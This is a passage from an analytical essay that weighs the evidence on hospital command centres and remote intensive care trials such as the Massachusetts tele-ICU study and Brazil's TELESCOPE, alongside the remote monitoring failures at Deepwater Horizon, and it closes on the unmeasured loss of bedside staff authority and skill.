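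Staff at Humber River wrote the review, and some of them later published the hospital's figures in more detail. *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grosman-Rimon, Wegier and colleagues, 2024) covers 168,029 admissions from 2016 to 2021. The hospital opened its centre in 2017 to improve patient flow, and in 2019 added displays that warn of deteriorating patients. Neither the overall death rate nor the rate of cardiac arrests, strokes, respiratory arrests and sepsis acquired in hospital changed significantly.

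Only 810 patients had such events in six years, or about 11 a month, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Keeping the rates steady through a pandemic may also have been an achievement, but without a comparison hospital there is no way to tell. Waiting times did improve. Nine in ten emergency patients who needed a bed got one within 13 hours in 2016, and within eight hours by 2021.

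In *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, Paterson, Chari and colleagues (2024) found 73 papers about command centres that manage patient flow, but concluded that design for the people who use these centres was only starting to be addressed.

### Remote intensive care in Massachusetts

Remote intensive care has a longer record. A specialist team in another building or city follows patients through cameras and electronic records and talks to bedside staff.

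The most influential favourable result comes from Lilly, Cody and colleagues' 2011 paper, *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*. They followed 6,290 adults in seven intensive care units at a Massachusetts medical centre as the units gained remote teams one by one. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, and the average hospital stay fell from 13.3 days to 9.8.

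After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.40, so the odds of dying were 60% lower with the remote team. The raw death rates give an odds ratio of only about 0.85, so most of the reported benefit comes from the adjustment. If the adjustment is right, the death rate for patients like those in the earlier period would have fallen from 13.6% to about 6%. That is a very large effect for a change in how a hospital is run, and the estimate depends on the researchers having measured severity of illness equally well before and after the new system arrived.

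The figures for pneumonia caught on a ventilator raise a similar doubt. The rate fell from 13% to 1.6%, while the share of patients who received the recommended preventive care rose from 33% to 52%. Even if that care prevented every case among the patients who received it, and the risk for everyone else stayed the same, the rate would have fallen only to about 9%. Something else must have changed, whether in the care or in how the hospital diagnosed pneumonia.

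Besides giving advice, the remote team checked whether bedside staff were following best practice, reviewed care plans for patients admitted at night, timed how quickly staff answered alarms, and could intervene if the response was slow and the patient unstable. The hospital called this "reengineering". The study tested it together with the cameras and screens, so it can't show how much the equipment contributed.

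### TELESCOPE in Brazil

Researchers in Brazil ran a stricter test, called TELESCOPE, from 2019 to 2021. They randomly assigned 30 intensive care units in public hospitals either to carry on as usual or to receive remote support. None of the units had regular daily rounds led by an intensivist, so there was room for improvement. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, a remote intensivist went through the patients with the local team by video every weekday. The remote doctors also held monthly meetings about each unit's performance and supplied 19 treatment protocols.

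Patients in the supported units stayed in intensive care for an average of 8.1 days, compared with 7.1 in the other units. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer, with a confidence interval from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer. The researchers had hoped to cut an eight-day stay by a day and a half, or about 19%, and the result makes a reduction that large very unlikely. In the supported units 41.6% of patients died in hospital, compared with 40.2% in the others. The evidence that support had no effect on deaths is weaker, because the adjusted figures are compatible with a fall of about four percentage points.

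The trial is less precise than its 15,230 patients suggest. Patients in the same unit share doctors, equipment and local habits, so each additional patient adds less information than one from a new unit would. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of patients per unit and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients in the same unit are. With about 508 patients per unit and an ICC of 0.018, the divisor is about 10. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, used this method to calculate that the trial was worth about 1,505 independent patients. They rated the evidence on length of stay as moderately certain, and the evidence on mortality in intensive care as very uncertain.

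The remote doctors were also absent most of the time. They discussed patients on 32,074 of the 46,920 patient-days when a round was due, or 68%. No rounds were due at weekends or on holidays, so across all 67,367 patient-days in the supported units, patients went without a remote discussion more than half the time. TELESCOPE therefore tested daily consultation rather than continuous monitoring, and it provides little evidence on whether somebody watching a screen at 3 a.m. would have caught a patient getting worse.

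ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024), from one of the institutes that led the trial, offers further explanations. The remote support centred on a doctor and may have neglected nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy, and some units may have lacked the staff or equipment to act on the advice. The pandemic strained both groups, but the researchers saw no clear reason for it to have affected them differently.

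### Trials since then

Two randomised trials in Germany also failed to show that patients did better. In the Berlin trial, remote support helped units better meet some quality standards, but deaths within 180 days were almost the same with and without it. In the other, the death rate in intensive care was more than twice as high with telemedicine, but staff had tended to use the service for sicker patients. After adjustment for age and severity of illness, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

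Non-randomised studies report much more favourable results than randomised trials. *Telemedicine in Intensive Care Units*, a review of the research, counted 19 studies that measured mortality, of which 13 found a significant fall. None of the three randomised trials found one.

The Brazilian study *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (2026) also found lower mortality among COVID-19 patients whom a remote specialist had discussed during rounds on a larger share of their days in intensive care. Early deaths could produce this result even if the rounds did nothing, because a patient who arrives on a Friday night and dies on Sunday may never have been due for one.

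Pscheidl and colleagues searched for new randomised trials up to September 2025 and found none that qualified. The next major result should come from TELESCOPE 2, which ran in 25 Brazilian units from January 2024 to January 2026. Dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026) set out their analysis plan in October, in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, but have not yet reported results. The new trial adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, along with help in managing quality and safety. The researchers designed it to detect a reduction in length of stay of about 14%, or 1.1 days.

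### Who could act, and whether anyone listened

Remote teams may have had different results because they had different levels of authority. The Massachusetts team could intervene, while the remote doctors in TELESCOPE could only recommend. An earlier review by Kalvelage and colleagues (2021) concluded that remote care reduced mortality when the remote team had the authority to make decisions. But it compared different hospitals and pooled adjusted results with unadjusted ones, which Pscheidl and colleagues consider misleading. None of the 26 studies in their review compared one kind of remote care with another, so nobody has yet directly tested whether authority matters.

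Bedside staff in TELESCOPE accepted most of the advice they received. The remote doctors made 151,723 recommendations, nearly five a day for each patient they discussed, and local teams accepted 74% of them. Since patients still did no better, giving the remote doctors more authority would have helped only if the rejected quarter mattered most. Much of the advice may also have been sound but minor, or length of stay may have depended on things no doctor could change, such as whether another ward had a free bed.

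The evidence on how staff feel about remote teams is thin but mostly positive. In *Survey to evaluate clinical benefits and acceptance* (2026), most of the 30 staff who answered at ten sites in four countries felt well supported and trusted the remote team. The sample is small, and dissatisfied staff may not have replied. *Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use*, based on interviews in one established programme, found that staff valued the quicker response to urgent needs but saw a clear need for better communication and collaboration. A larger study by Kahn and colleagues, with 222 interviews, identified leadership as one of three influences on whether remote intensive care worked. According to *Leadership in the context of digital health services*, this included how managers defined the remote team's role and settled conflicts.

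### Deepwater Horizon: data on shore, nobody on watch

Offshore drilling has no comparable trials, but one disaster happened on a rig that was sending its data ashore. On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A contractor on the rig had been recording pressures and flows and transmitting them live. Engineers at BP's offices in Houston could open the same charts as the crew, but nobody there was assigned that evening to watch for a kick, an inflow of oil or gas that can lead to a blowout.

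Warning signs were visible before the first explosion. From about 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have fallen, because the pumps were running at a steady rate and lighter seawater was replacing heavy drilling mud. The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08, but the pressure kept rising. The first explosion came at about 9:49.

Someone in Houston who noticed at 9:08 would have had about 40 minutes to act. They couldn't have closed the well themselves, so they would have had to phone the rig and persuade the crew, who had the authority and equipment to do it. They would also have lacked a useful flow measurement for the last part of the operation, because the crew sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the contractor's flow meter. The rig's owner, Transocean, had another meter that still worked, but its readings weren't sent off the rig.

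A better opportunity came earlier, after the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding. The pressure in the drill pipe should have settled at zero but was 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation and declared the test a success. At 8:52 p.m. BP's senior man on the rig discussed the result by phone with an engineer in Houston. According to the chief counsel of the presidential commission on the spill, the engineer objected that a properly arranged test couldn't give those readings, but was told that the people on the rig were satisfied.

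That call counts against the view that people on site should always have the final say. The people at the well were wrong, and the expert hundreds of miles away had spotted the contradiction but did not pursue it. Staff at a round-the-clock monitoring desk might have raised the same objection and received the same answer, unless the company had a rule that work stopped until both sides could explain the reading.

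The commission argued that safety shouldn't depend on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment. Part of its remedy was displays that would automatically alert the crew to anomalies, which would have helped on the rig as much as on shore.

The US National Academies later examined whether the government should require companies to monitor offshore wells remotely. Their 2016 report, *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, saw value in having a second group of people watch a well, but advised against a uniform requirement and recommended deciding by the risk and complexity of each operation. The committee also noted a concern that monitoring from shore could weaken the rig crew's authority or make it unclear who was accountable. Norway's onshore centres had shown that onshore and offshore staff could work well together, but on a platform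 designed for that arrangement.

### What the better results have in common

The programmes with the best results had people or software watching continuously and a quick way to get someone to the patient. Kaiser's remote nurses called a nurse whose job was to respond, and the Massachusetts team could step in when bedside staff were slow to respond. Bradford's displays mainly helped staff manage beds, which affects patient survival only indirectly. TELESCOPE offered good advice, but at scheduled times, and on Deepwater Horizon no one was assigned to watch the data. It makes sense that information from a central room saves lives only when it reaches someone who can act on it in time.

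But study design separates the good results from the disappointing ones at least as well. Most of the large benefits come from studies that compared a hospital with its own past, and they shrink or disappear in studies with a comparison hospital or random assignment. Kaiser's staggered introduction is the main exception, which is a reason to take it seriously. Until a trial randomises hospitals to continuous monitoring by staff who have the power to intervene, the Massachusetts result could reflect either better central monitoring or a weaker study. The evidence suggests that central monitoring can help, but a display alone has not been shown to save lives, and the average benefit is probably smaller than enthusiasts report.

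### Nobody measured displacement

None of these outcome studies measured whether bedside staff lost authority, presence, practice or credibility. Patients could have shorter stays and fewer deaths for years while staff were losing any of these. Pscheidl and colleagues found that no study in their review assessed whether staff, patients or families accepted the service, and they list reduced human contact at the bedside as a possible harm that needs investigating.

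TELESCOPE's record of accepted recommendations comes closest, but it shows only how often the local team followed the remote doctor, not how often the remote doctor changed course because a nurse in the room disagreed. It also can't show whether the local team trusted the remote doctor too much, because nobody recorded how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those the team accepted.

A trial could measure both without much extra work. Independent doctors could review a sample of the recommendations, and researchers could note who proposed each change of plan and who gave way. To test for lost skill, they would also have to switch the service off. In TELESCOPE 2 every unit eventually gets remote support, so the trial will compare units before and after they get it but won't show how they do if it is withdrawn. If researchers withdrew the support, as Pedersen and colleagues did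 with the AI for colonoscopy, a unit that had learned from the specialists should do better than it did at the start, while one that had come to depend on them might do worse.
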